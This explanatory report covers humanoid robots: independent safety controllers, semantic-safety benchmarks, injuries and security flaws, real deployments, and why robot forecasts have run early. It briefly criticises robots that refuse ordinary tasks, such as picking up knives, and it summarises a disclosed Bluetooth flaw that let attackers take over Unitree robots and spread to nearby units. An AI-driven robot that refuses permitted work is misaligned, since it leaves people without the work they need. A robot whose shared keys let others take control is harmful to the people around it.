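Mathematical proof is the other possibility. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, which in practice often means that a method worked better in some trials. They find that formal methods can keep a robot within simple limits if the equations describing its movement are accurate, but that support is weak for long jobs with a lot of contact. For example, a proof that the robot won't drop the wet glass needs a value for friction, which the robot doesn't know.

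### What an independent safety controller can do

Engineers don't have to trust the policy if they put a simpler safety controller between it and the motors. This controller checks each movement the policy outputs against fixed limits and slows or stops the robot if necessary. If it runs on separate hardware that meets level d, it should enforce those limits whatever the policy outputs.

The separation formula gives an example of such a limit. If the robot brakes evenly, it covers *v*ᵣ*t*ₛ/2 while stopping, and rearranging the formula for a person at distance *d* gives

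*v*ᵣ ≤ (*d* − *C* − *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ)) / (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ/2).

With the earlier values for the arm, the controller would allow 1 metre per second when the person is 1.3 metres away and 0.5 metres per second at 1.15 metres. It would stop the arm when the person is 1 metre away. A slower arm also stops sooner, so a good controller could allow slightly higher speeds. The calculation needs one distance measurement and a few fixed numbers, and engineers can test it exhaustively.

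Companies are building more elaborate safety systems, which should cause fewer needless stops than a scanner that halts the robot whenever anything crosses a line. Nvidia has announced one for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot only when conditions are unsafe. Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, makes controllers that combine data from the robot's own sensors and from others mounted around the workplace, so the robot can account for a person's position and pose.

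But the more the safety controller has to recognize, the harder it is to certify. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle without identifying it. Recognizing a person's pose usually takes a neural network, which brings back the problem the separate controller was supposed to avoid. Amit Goel of Nvidia told Mint that the "safety brain and the functional brain" need to communicate often. That makes sense for a robot working in a crowd, but engineers then have to show that a fault in the functional side can't cause errors in the safety side.

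The controller also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. An arm on a table can just stop, but a balancing robot could fall if it did. Even a stable robot may be holding a patient halfway out of bed, where stopping is dangerous and letting go is worse. The controller would need a tested way to finish or reverse each action that can't safely be stopped midway, and a general-purpose robot performs many different actions.

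A controller that checks only speed, force and distance will allow any slow, gentle movement within its limits, including pouring bleach.

### Tests of semantic safety

Preventing that requires the robot to understand what it is handling, and researchers have begun to test this separately. In March 2025 Google DeepMind published ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can recognise undesirable actions and instructions. Some questions are based on hospital reports of real injuries, so the benchmark covers mundane household accidents as well as the more dramatic scenarios of science fiction. The researchers also tested "constitutions", which are lists of plain-language rules given to a model before it answers. AI-generated rules worked better than rules written by people, and the highest rate of agreement with human judgement was 84.3%.

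That leaves disagreement on about one question in six, surely including some on which reasonable people would disagree too. AI models have also improved a great deal since early 2025, and Google DeepMind released an expanded ASIMOV that September, with video and new kinds of question. The 84.3% figure can't be converted into dangerous actions per hour, because many of the questions were chosen for their difficulty. A robot may go all day without meeting a situation as awkward as the ones in the benchmark.

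A good score also covers only part of the problem. Nearly any recent language model can explain why bleach and ammonia shouldn't be mixed, but a robot also has to notice that an unlabelled bucket smells of ammonia, or remember what somebody poured into it ten minutes ago. Most robots have no sense of smell and little memory. The robot's policy then has to act on the warning. Kim and colleagues found a shortage of safety benchmarks made for robots that handle objects, and existing ones often test only one stage, such as whether a written plan is safe. Before anyone relies on a robot's judgement, it would make sense to test it in a real kitchen with harmless liquids in the bottles.

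A robot can also be too careful to be useful. One that refuses to pick up knives avoids one kind of accident but can't cook. A good test would therefore count unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous actions.

Progress in general AI should help robots most with semantic safety. Better knowledge and reasoning can stop a robot from putting a metal dish in the microwave, but they don't reduce the 700 joules of energy in a fall.

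### Injuries and security flaws

In June 2026 a humanoid robot performing martial arts at a public show in China's Xinjiang region kicked a small child in the stomach. The child doubled over in pain but was not seriously injured, according to local reports cited in Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026). The video shows the child standing next to the robot, probably a Unitree G1, as it swings its leg in a wide arc. The robot could have caused this accident without malfunctioning, since it was performing a kick and nobody had kept the audience back. The accident resembles the factory deaths of the early 1980s more than a failure of artificial intelligence, and a rope three metres from the stage would probably have prevented it.

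Another widely shared video from 2026 showed a humanoid dancing out of control in a restaurant. Humanoid makers told Mint that they know of no one killed or seriously hurt by their robots. That is mildly reassuring, but companies are not neutral judges of their own products, and many humanoids have so far worked behind barriers or far from the public. A clean record is weak evidence of safety unless we also know how many hours the robots have spent within reach of people. If that total were 100,000 hours, the rate of serious injury could still be as high as one every 33,000 hours (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence), which is about 11 years of eight-hour days for a single robot.

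A robot can also become dangerous if someone else takes control of it. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth system that several Unitree robots, including the G1, used to connect to Wi-Fi. The robots all had the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone within Bluetooth range who knew the keys could run their own commands with full control of the robot's computer. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby.

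Most of the failure rates above don't apply to this kind of attack, because they assume that faults occur at random and rarely all at once. An attacker can choose the worst moment and use the same flaw on every robot in a building. The EU's machinery regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-related software against both accidental and deliberate corruption. The independent controller also helps against attacks, but only if the computer that the attacker has taken over can't change the controller's limits. If a software update sent over Wi-Fi can raise the robot's maximum speed, anyone who breaks into the update system can raise it too.

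## What work do general-purpose robots do today?

General-purpose robots do very little regular work at the end of 2026. Most humanoids that companies have shipped perform for audiences, record training data or serve as research equipment. A much smaller number move parts and boxes in factories and warehouses, usually doing one job each, and a few do housework for paying customers.

### Humanoids beside other robots

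Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. The IFR also counted humanoids for the first time. It found that 7,000 were sold worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Factories therefore installed about 85 ordinary robots for every humanoid sold. Annual installations are a fairer comparison than the 5 million robots in operation, which accumulated over many years.

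Most robots that work outside factories are also specialized. Companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to another IFR announcement, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Nearly half of them transport goods, and other large groups guide visitors or clean floors.

Two market research firms give far higher figures for 2025 than the IFR's 7,000 humanoids. Counterpoint estimated 16,000 installations, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026), and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 shipments. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The IFR counts only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres, which excludes Unitree's popular G1, but it doesn't require legs. Unitree objects to counting wheeled robots as humanoids and says it has built 18,000 two-legged ones, according to Xataka's *Los envíos de robots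 humanoides se han triplicado*.

Humanoid robot shipments grew quickly in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also reports counts of 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the 19,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

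### What buyers use humanoids for

More than 60% of the humanoids Counterpoint counted went to entertainment, data collection or research. The table applies Counterpoint's percentages, as reported by Xataka, to 22,000 shipments.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
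| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Much of the entertainment demand comes from China, where companies rent out AgiBot's small X2 humanoid for shows. Data production means recording training examples, mostly by teleoperation. The Hindustan Times reports that AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" for this, with a mock convenience store inside. The Chinese company Galbot supplies service robots to automated pharmacies.

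Smart Analytics Global found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same six months, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint's categories for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37%. Adding paid entertainment would bring Counterpoint's total to 70%, but it isn't clear whether Smart Analytics counts performances as commercial use.

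Other evidence fits Counterpoint's figures better. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of deployments in 2025. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that, according to Unitree's share prospectus, universities and research institutions bought 70% to 74% of the humanoids the company sold that year, and only about 9% went to industrial work. The prospectus is good evidence because Unitree would have good reason to emphasize industrial customers to investors.

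Like research laboratories, Chinese state-owned companies may have unusual motives for buying humanoids. Their orders may reflect government policy as well as the value of the robots' work. According to Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, Chinese orders were worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Many came from state-owned companies, which wanted humanoids for power plants, data centres or entertainment.

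Blake Griffin of the research firm Interact Analysis told Manufacturing Dive that humanoids had virtually no "real-world applications" in 2025 and 2026. He overstates this slightly, since a few humanoids do have ordinary jobs, but he is right about most of them.

### From production to regular work

Companies publish production figures much more readily than details of what their robots do afterwards. Interesting Engineering compiled most of the figures below in July 2026. AgiBot's figures come from the company, and those for 2026 shipments come from Counterpoint.

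| Company | Made or shipped | Known to be at work |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 15,000 made by June 2026 | Groups of robots at two factories; total undisclosed |
| Unitree | More than 5,500 shipped in 2025, and 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | About 9% of 2025 sales went to industry |
| UBTECH | About 1,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Figure | More than 350 of its Figure 03 model made by April 2026 | Undisclosed |
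| Agility | Between 40 and 150 in customers' hands | Nine sites |
| 1X | Factory designed to make about 10,000 a year | Deliveries unverified |
| Tesla | None confirmed from its new production line by July 2026 | None confirmed from that line |

News reports often call robots "deployed" when manufacturers have only shipped them. Robotics & Automation News wrote in January 2026 that AgiBot had deployed more than 5,000 humanoids. Counterpoint's count of AgiBot's 2025 shipments was about the same. At the time, most of the industry's customers wanted robots for shows, research or data collection.

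Counterpoint's percentages imply that about 3,900 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. Many of these are probably in pilots too. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". So there are probably hundreds or low thousands of humanoids doing work that someone depends on, but there is no reliable public count.

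### Figure 02 at BMW

BMW's ten-month pilot in South Carolina is one of the best-documented cases. Figure 02 robots handled 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. Figure says the robots contributed to more than 30,000 cars, or about three parts per car.

Positioning parts for welding is useful work that requires more accuracy than carrying boxes. But it was the robots' only job, the parts were familiar, the fixture stayed in the same place, and BMW prepared the site by adding barriers and improving wireless coverage. Such preparation can cost more than the robot. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that the robot accounts for only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deployment (Jacobs, *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*).

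The robots also seem to have taken a long time to reach full use. Figure describes daily ten-hour shifts, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, and ten months have about 215 weekdays. Either the robots didn't work full shifts throughout the pilot, or the total leaves out time they spent waiting. If several robots shared the 1,250 hours, each worked even less.

The totals don't show how often a robot misplaced a part or a worker had to step in. The pilot shows that a humanoid can do months of productive factory work, but not that a humanoid was the cheapest way to do it.

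### Digit in warehouses

Agility's two-legged Digit robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to Interesting Engineering. They mainly pick up and carry items for customers that include Amazon and the car-parts supplier Schaeffler.

Estimates of the number of Digits vary widely. Interesting Engineering's best estimate is 75, while Jacobs reports that Agility has deployed "hundreds of units". Unitree's prospectus says that Agility shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025. These figures may mix robots at work with test machines and robots in storage.

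The hours worked are more informative. If there are 75 robots, each has worked about 870 hours on average, or 108 eight-hour shifts. Together, they have worked about as many hours as 33 full-time employees do in a year. This shows that the robots can keep working outside a laboratory, but it is very little for a company that hopes to replace warehouse labour on a large scale.

Brooks's company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of Baxters and a similar stationary robot, Sawyer, between 2012 and 2018. Brooks reports that one Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours when its owner shut it down in late 2025. It ran for more than half as many hours as Agility's whole fleet, presumably because it stayed in one place and didn't have to balance.

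Digit can do more than Sawyer because it can walk between workstations. But most of its paid work is still carrying things, and at least some Digits work inside a cage. Digit's deployment at nine sites is evidence that Agility can install the same robot repeatedly, which is a commercial achievement, but not that a Digit could quickly switch to a different job.

### Factory work in China

From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang, loading, unloading and moving materials. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports AgiBot's claims that they placed items to within a millimetre and distinguished good products from faulty ones with 100% success.

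Eight robots running for six full days would accumulate about 1,150 robot-hours, almost as many as BMW's pilot recorded in ten months. The article describes the run as "prototype validation", although AgiBot calls it a deployment. Six days is too short to show that the factory depends on the robots. The perfect success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many products were faulty. If a robot correctly identified all of ten faulty tablets, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence.

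In August, Counterpoint listed groups of AgiBot's G2 robots at Longcheer and at Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts. The listing gives some outside support to the claim that AgiBot has factory customers, but it isn't an independent test of how well the robots work.

AgiBot says that the first workstation took about four months to bring into service and that copies took one or two weeks. One or two weeks is impressive, because slow installation is a major obstacle to factory automation. But the robot couldn't just be put in place and left to learn the first job, and a factory that changes its products every few months would care more about how long the next new job takes.

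A robot at the battery maker CATL seems closer to regular use. CATL put it on a production line to fit connectors, fully replacing manual labour for that operation, according to Kommersant's *IFR*, a Russian news report. The reported accuracy was above 99%. This could be good enough if the line detects every bad connection and a worker can correct it, but an undetected one could be a serious fault in a battery. The work is also narrow, and whether or not the robot has a human shape, fitting connectors all day is much closer to conventional automation than to tidying an unfamiliar room.

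### Home robots

1X began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. By July 2026 it had more than 10,000 pre-orders and a new factory, according to Interesting Engineering. Pre-orders don't show whether NEO works in people's homes, and as of July nobody had independently verified how many robots 1X had delivered.

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how much of NEO's work 1X's remote operators do, though this matters a great deal for the business. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour of remote help a week, 1X would need 250 operators working 40-hour weeks, even if they had no idle time between sessions.

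Some rivals charge for a robot's work instead of selling the robot. Tau Robotics brings a humanoid to homes in San Francisco and charges $60 an hour for cleaning, according to the Hindustan Times. The price of a month with NEO would buy a little over eight hours of cleaning. Customers don't have to buy and maintain an expensive machine, but it's unclear from the hourly price how fast the robot cleans or how much help it needs.

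Tau's price may also have little to do with its costs, because the company collects training data in the homes it cleans. Another company, Asimov, collects training data in homes by having human cleaners wear sensors. Customers get three hours free, and later visits start at $10 an hour. A human cleaner from Asimov can cost a sixth as much as Tau's robot, though this comparison leaves out the value of the data to either company.

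Weave Robotics has placed laundry-folding robots in several San Francisco laundromats. A laundromat is a sensible place to begin because the robot has plenty of clothes to fold and doesn't need to search for them. UBTECH has created a home brand for companionship, education and entertainment, which avoids most of the difficulties of physical housework.

Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes was a test, not a delivery of 30 working household robots. The evidence so far suggests that home humanoids are early products and paid experiments, but it doesn't show that thousands of families already rely on them for housework.

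### Brooks's list, checked at the end of 2026

On 1 January 2026, Brooks listed twelve reasons to doubt humanoid companies' promises. Some were things the robots couldn't do, and others were problems with how companies demonstrated or promoted them. The table shows how well the evidence available at the end of the year supported each point.

| Brooks's point | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids have shown no practical work | Overtaken | BMW's pilot and Digit's paid work |
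| Their grasping is too slow | Still true of most tests | The best policies in PhAIL took seven times as long as a person controlling the same arm |
| They haven't shown human-like use of many fingers | Disputed | AgiBot's spin-off showed a hand doing embroidery, but not finding and handling unseen objects |
| Live demonstrations of handling objects use teleoperation | Disputed | AgiBot reports factory work by its robots, but some public demonstrations still use operators |
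| Plans for homes involve remote operators | Still true of NEO | Owners book operators for harder chores |
| Walking humanoids are unsafe near people | Still true | They can fall on someone, and no finished standard covers them |
| They can't get up after a fall | Overtaken | Researchers trained a Unitree G1 to stand up unaided in 2025 |
| Their batteries last minutes | Disputed | Unitree advertises about two hours for the G1, and Figure about five for Figure 03 |
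| They can't recharge themselves | Overtaken | UBTECH showed its Walker S2 changing its own battery in 2025 |
| They can't physically support people who need care | Still true | There is no good public evidence of humanoids doing this in regular care |
| Chief executives promise that they will soon do nearly everything, but they do none of it | Disputed | They do a few jobs, but no robot has shown anything like the promised range |
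| Promised adoption is implausibly fast | Still true | One promise would put humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030, or about 13 million, while Counterpoint expects about 50,000 shipments worldwide in 2026 |

The three points that events have overtaken were already open to challenge when Brooks published the list. BMW's pilot had finished, UBTECH had shown the battery change, and the G1 could get up under test conditions. Brooks may reasonably have wanted evidence from ordinary use rather than from a company film or a laboratory, but his claims weren't limited to ordinary use, and a robot that can get up from a clear floor has some ability to recover from a fall.

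A robot's battery may also not last as long as advertised during a busy shift, because walking with boxes uses more energy than standing still. Changing batteries can solve this. Kommersant reports Figure's claim that several humanoids sorted parcels continuously for about 200 hours without operators stepping in. If operators didn't help with charging either, the robots must have managed their own power, perhaps by taking turns. The claim is the company's own and covers only one repetitive task.

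Brooks's points about teleoperation are harder to settle because autonomy isn't all or nothing. A factory robot may run alone for most of a shift and still need someone to restart it. At an industry conference in late 2025, the head of Gatlin Robotics used a headset to steer a cleaning robot as it tried to scrub a brick wall. That demonstration fits Brooks's description, but it doesn't show that every robot on display worked the same way. Companies could settle the question by reporting the minutes of human help per hour for each demonstration.

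The points about safety and care have proved the most accurate. Digit can carry boxes in a caged area away from people, but a caregiver has to touch the person they are helping. Humanoids can therefore become much more useful in warehouses without getting any closer to doing care work.

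## Why have forecasts about robots so often been too early?

People have forecast capable robots for at least 60 years, and most of the famous forecasts whose dates have passed were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In January 2007 Bill Gates's Scientific American article "A Robot in Every Home" compared robotics with the personal computer industry of the mid-1970s, just before it took off. The table lists both alongside later forecasts, including some that did well.

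| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines can do any work a person can | 1965 | 1985 | Missed |
| South Korean government, as Gates reported it: a robot in every home there | By 2007 | 2013 | Missed |
| Gates: robots become an ordinary part of daily life | 2007 | No date | Impossible to score |
| AI researchers: a robot can fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Missed |
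| AI researchers: AI can write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Happened early |
| Executives: 18 predictions about self-driving cars | By 2017 | 2025 or earlier | None met, by Brooks's count |
| Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed |
| Musk: a prototype humanoid | 2021 | 2022 | Met |
| Musk: Optimus robots working in Tesla's factories | April 2024 | End of 2024 | Missed |
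| Musk: roughly 10,000 Optimus robots built | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Waymo: robotaxis in two more American cities | By January 2025 | End of 2025 | Met |

Gates expected specialized devices that people might not even call robots, and he was partly right. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. But a robot vacuum cleaner does only a small part of the housework.

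The self-driving predictions come from a chart in Brooks's January 2026 scorecard. It lists twenty, eighteen of them due by the end of 2025, and he found that none had come true by then. He doesn't count a car as self-driving if it can ask a person for help, so a more lenient judge might consider a few of the predictions late rather than failed. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis by 2020, described in Verdict, would fail under any definition, because Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in 2025 with 30 cars, each with a Tesla employee in the front seat.

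Waymo did much better with more modest forecasts. It planned to add two cities in 2025 and added Austin and Atlanta. It then promised five more for 2026, and in the middle of that year Brooks still expected it to deliver. Each forecast covered only a year, and Waymo already had a working service to copy in new cities.

### The moving dates for Optimus

Musk announced a humanoid robot in 2021 with a person in a skintight outfit on stage, and promised a prototype for the following year. Tesla showed one as promised. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker*, from a company that sells market reports, counts eleven promises about the robot and finds that Tesla has clearly kept only this one. That count is a bit harsh, since some of the other promises, such as a robot that fetches groceries, may never have had a firm date.

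Promises with firm dates have been missed too. In April 2024 Musk said that Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025. By July he had moved both dates back by about a year (Morris, 2024). In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 robots that year, according to Electrek, although other reports give the target as 5,000. Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) reported that Tesla had built only a few hundred in nearly eight months. Fast Company Middle East cites two people in the supply chain who claim that Tesla bought parts for 1,200 robots and built close to 1,000 before production halted.

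In October 2025 Musk said he hoped mass production of Tesla's Optimus robot would start by the end of 2026 (Sun, 2025, *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target*). In January 2026 he admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. He also warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow" because almost everything in the robot is new (Fortune, 2026).

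A date that keeps slipping can still arrive. Suppose a target is *R* years away and its due date moves back by *s* years for every year that passes. The remaining time then shrinks by 1 − *s* years each year, so the target arrives after

*R*/(1 − *s*) years.

If a robot is promised in two years and the date slips by six months every year, the robot will arrive in four years. If *s*, the number of years the date slips per year, stays at 1 or more, the robot never arrives. The Optimus dates slipped by about a year in the three months after April 2024, which makes *s* about 4. The target for volume production slipped more slowly, by at most a year in the 15 months to October 2025, so *s* was no more than 0.8. At 0.8, reaching a target takes five times as long as promised. These are too few dates to extrapolate from, but this calculation is a useful check on any company that has announced a date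 more than once.

Tesla has met other targets late. Musk wanted the company to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017, and it managed this about six months later. But the Model 3 already worked and Tesla only had to build it faster, whereas Optimus still has to learn to do a job.

### Brooks's forecasts, scored by Brooks

Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review it every year until 2050. His two main labels are "NET 2028", for something he expects no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2028", for something he expects by then. The table gives his main predictions about physical robots and where he thought they stood in mid-2026.

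| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot carries a parcel from a van into a house, in a lab demonstration | NET 2025 | No plausible demonstration yet |
| The same robot in regular use | NET 2028 | Already counted as correct |
| Robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Already counted as correct |
| Robot gets around almost any American home, in a lab demonstration | NET 2026 | No demonstration yet |
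| The same robot as an expensive product | NET 2030 | Open, but "in real danger" |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| Robot seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |

This is a good record, but "no earlier than" (NET) forecasts make it easier to achieve. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens too soon, so it is correct even if the event never happens. Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes came after Brooks wrote his mid-2026 review, and his "NET 2026" forecast is correct whether or not the trial counts as a demonstration of a robot that can get around a home.

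He also judges his own predictions, and the result can depend on how he defines the terms. In 2018 he wrote that a robotaxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He didn't mark himself wrong, because people can help the cars remotely and because the cars are still more limited than human drivers in where they will stop. For another prediction, that 50 big American cities would not have robotaxis before 2028, he decided to count services that use remote helpers. Waymo would have had to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong, so this decision didn't put his prediction at risk.

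Brooks's forecasts were still useful. In 2018 many executives were promising the opposite, and someone who believed Brooks would have lost much less money than someone who believed them. A fairer comparison would have both sides give probabilities and use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Sceptics would then be penalised for being wrong too. Suppose Brooks had given a care robot a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a manufacturer had given it 60%. If no such robot arrives by then, Brooks's penalty is 0.01 and the manufacturer's is 0.36. If one does, Brooks's penalty is 0.81 and the manufacturer's is 0.16.

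Brooks's "BY" forecasts are riskier, and their results are mixed. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he reasonably counts large language models as that advance. He also predicted that tourists would be making suborbital space flights more than once a week by 2026, but they aren't flying that often. Brooks concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall, even though many readers thought him a pessimist.

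He made the opposite mistake about rockets, underestimating how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches. The total grew from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers are a better test than famous quotations, because the organizers collected the answers before anyone knew which would be wrong. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents gave 20 of 32 specific milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in 2026.

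The milestone for laundry was to fold it as well and as fast as an average clothing shop employee. The researchers' middle estimate of between five and six years, or about 2022, was too early. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 19 researchers gave a median of ten years for the same task, or 2029, with answers ranging from zero to 15 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in autumn 2023 a much larger group still expected folding laundry to become feasible within ten years.

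The expected date therefore moved back about seven years between 2016 and 2019, although the second sample was too small to establish the exact size of the shift. It is unclear whether robots have now reached the milestone. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed in under a year. Robots already fold clothes in laundromats, but nobody seems to have published a timed contest between one of them and a shop employee.

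Another milestone was a two-legged robot that beats the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. The 2016 estimate was about 2028, so it isn't due yet. Running is the kind of skill that robots learn well in simulation, so this forecast could easily be too late.

The 2019 group also gave a median forecast of five and a half years for robots to assemble IKEA furniture, or late 2024 to early 2025. The robots in the fleet study of October 2026 assembled a stool in 93.3% of attempts, but only after practising on that stool. If the task is to assemble any flat-pack furniture, the forecast was too early. The forecast for installing the electrical wiring in a new house was longer, at 17 years from 2023.

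Forecasts about text put the dates too late. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing that by 2023. When Grace and colleagues repeated their questions in 2023, the expected dates for 21 of the 32 milestones had moved earlier in a single year, and 11 had moved later. The average shift was one year earlier.

Even these surveys are imprecise, because the answers depend on the wording. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers who were asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task gave a median answer of 40 years. Those who were asked how likely such machines were to exist in 40 years gave a median answer of 30%. Missing a single milestone by two or three years may therefore mean very little.

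### Are the famous misses a fair sample?

Forecasts about robots have probably not been too early as often as it seems, because bold forecasts that fail are easier to remember. People remember Simon's forecast for this reason, but they would be unlikely to quote an engineer who said in 1965 that factory robots would spread slowly. Suppose 100 forecasts turn out too early and 100 too late, and writers remember 20% of the early ones and 2% of the late ones. They will have 20 early forecasts to quote and only two late ones, so they will conclude that forecasters are usually too optimistic, even though the full set was evenly balanced.

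News coverage adds a second bias by favouring the most exciting date. Suppose twenty executives each make an honest estimate that is right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of five years. On average, the earliest of the twenty estimates will be more than nine years too early (1.87 standard deviations). If reporters always put that estimate in the headline, the whole industry will seem to readers to be nine years too optimistic.

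Sets of forecasts collected in advance avoid the first problem. The eighteen self-driving predictions are one such set, since executives had made them all by 2017. None came true. If the predictions were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence. But executives copy each other's dates, so the set is closer to a handful of independent forecasts than to eighteen. Whoever drew up the chart may also have preferred bold predictions.

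Other sets of forecasts have been much more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews forecasts that people registered for 2025. Taken together, they were about right on benchmark scores and too low on AI companies' revenue. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that progress on artificial problems, such as chess and the bar exam, has often beaten expectations, while self-driving cars have repeatedly fallen short of them. It explains that an artificial task may have an easy solution that is useless in the real world.

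The laundry forecasts and the self-driving predictions fit that pattern, so the bias in famous examples isn't the only reason forecasts look too early. Technology doesn't arrive later than forecast as a general rule, but forecasts seem to have been too early mainly for machines that must act in places nobody has prepared for them.

### Demonstrations mistaken for products

In 2019 Ford and Agility released a video of a humanoid climbing out of a van and carrying a parcel to a front door. The pavement was wide, with one scooter in the way and three steps to climb. Brooks points out that seven years later robots are not much closer to doing even this as a service, let alone on a messier street.

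People who see a robot do a job once naturally underestimate the work that remains. Brooks's rule of thumb, in the slides for *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025), is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time at low cost. Each additional nine of reliability takes another ten years, so reaching 99.99% would take at least twenty.

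Self-driving cars fit this rule well. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and the first commercial services without a driver opened more than thirty years later. But the rule may be out of date for single tasks. In the fleet study, a day of practice on 96 robots cut failures at packing a phone box from about 21% to under 2%, a twelvefold reduction that would take slightly more than a decade by Brooks's rule. The robots worked at fixed test stations with technicians nearby, so the study didn't require most of the work that makes those ten years necessary, including making the machine cheap and finding out where it fails.

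Confusing demonstrations with products doesn't explain Simon's forecast, because he had no film of a robot doing housework. In the 1950s he had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic, and he seems to have wrongly assumed that manual work would be no harder.

### Four processes at different speeds

Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

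| Process | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Artificial neurons date from 1943, and neural networks took over image labelling after 2012 |
| Hype spreads | Very fast | San Francisco buses carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025 and were covered in them a year later |
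| A well-engineered product reaches mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix began in 1969, and Microsoft adopted its free descendant Linux in 2012 |
| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Shipping containers and electricity in homes |

There is also a short burst of progress between the first two stages, when a method has just begun to work and a major improvement appears about every six months. Anyone who sees only this burst will expect the later stages to move as fast. Brooks thinks this is how a new research result turns into a promise to replace most manual labour within a few years.

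The idea explains the 2017 predictions about self-driving cars. Image recognition had improved greatly in the previous five years, and executives seem to have assumed that cars would improve at the same rate. It also explains why Waymo's one-year forecasts were accurate, because the company was extrapolating from its own deployments.

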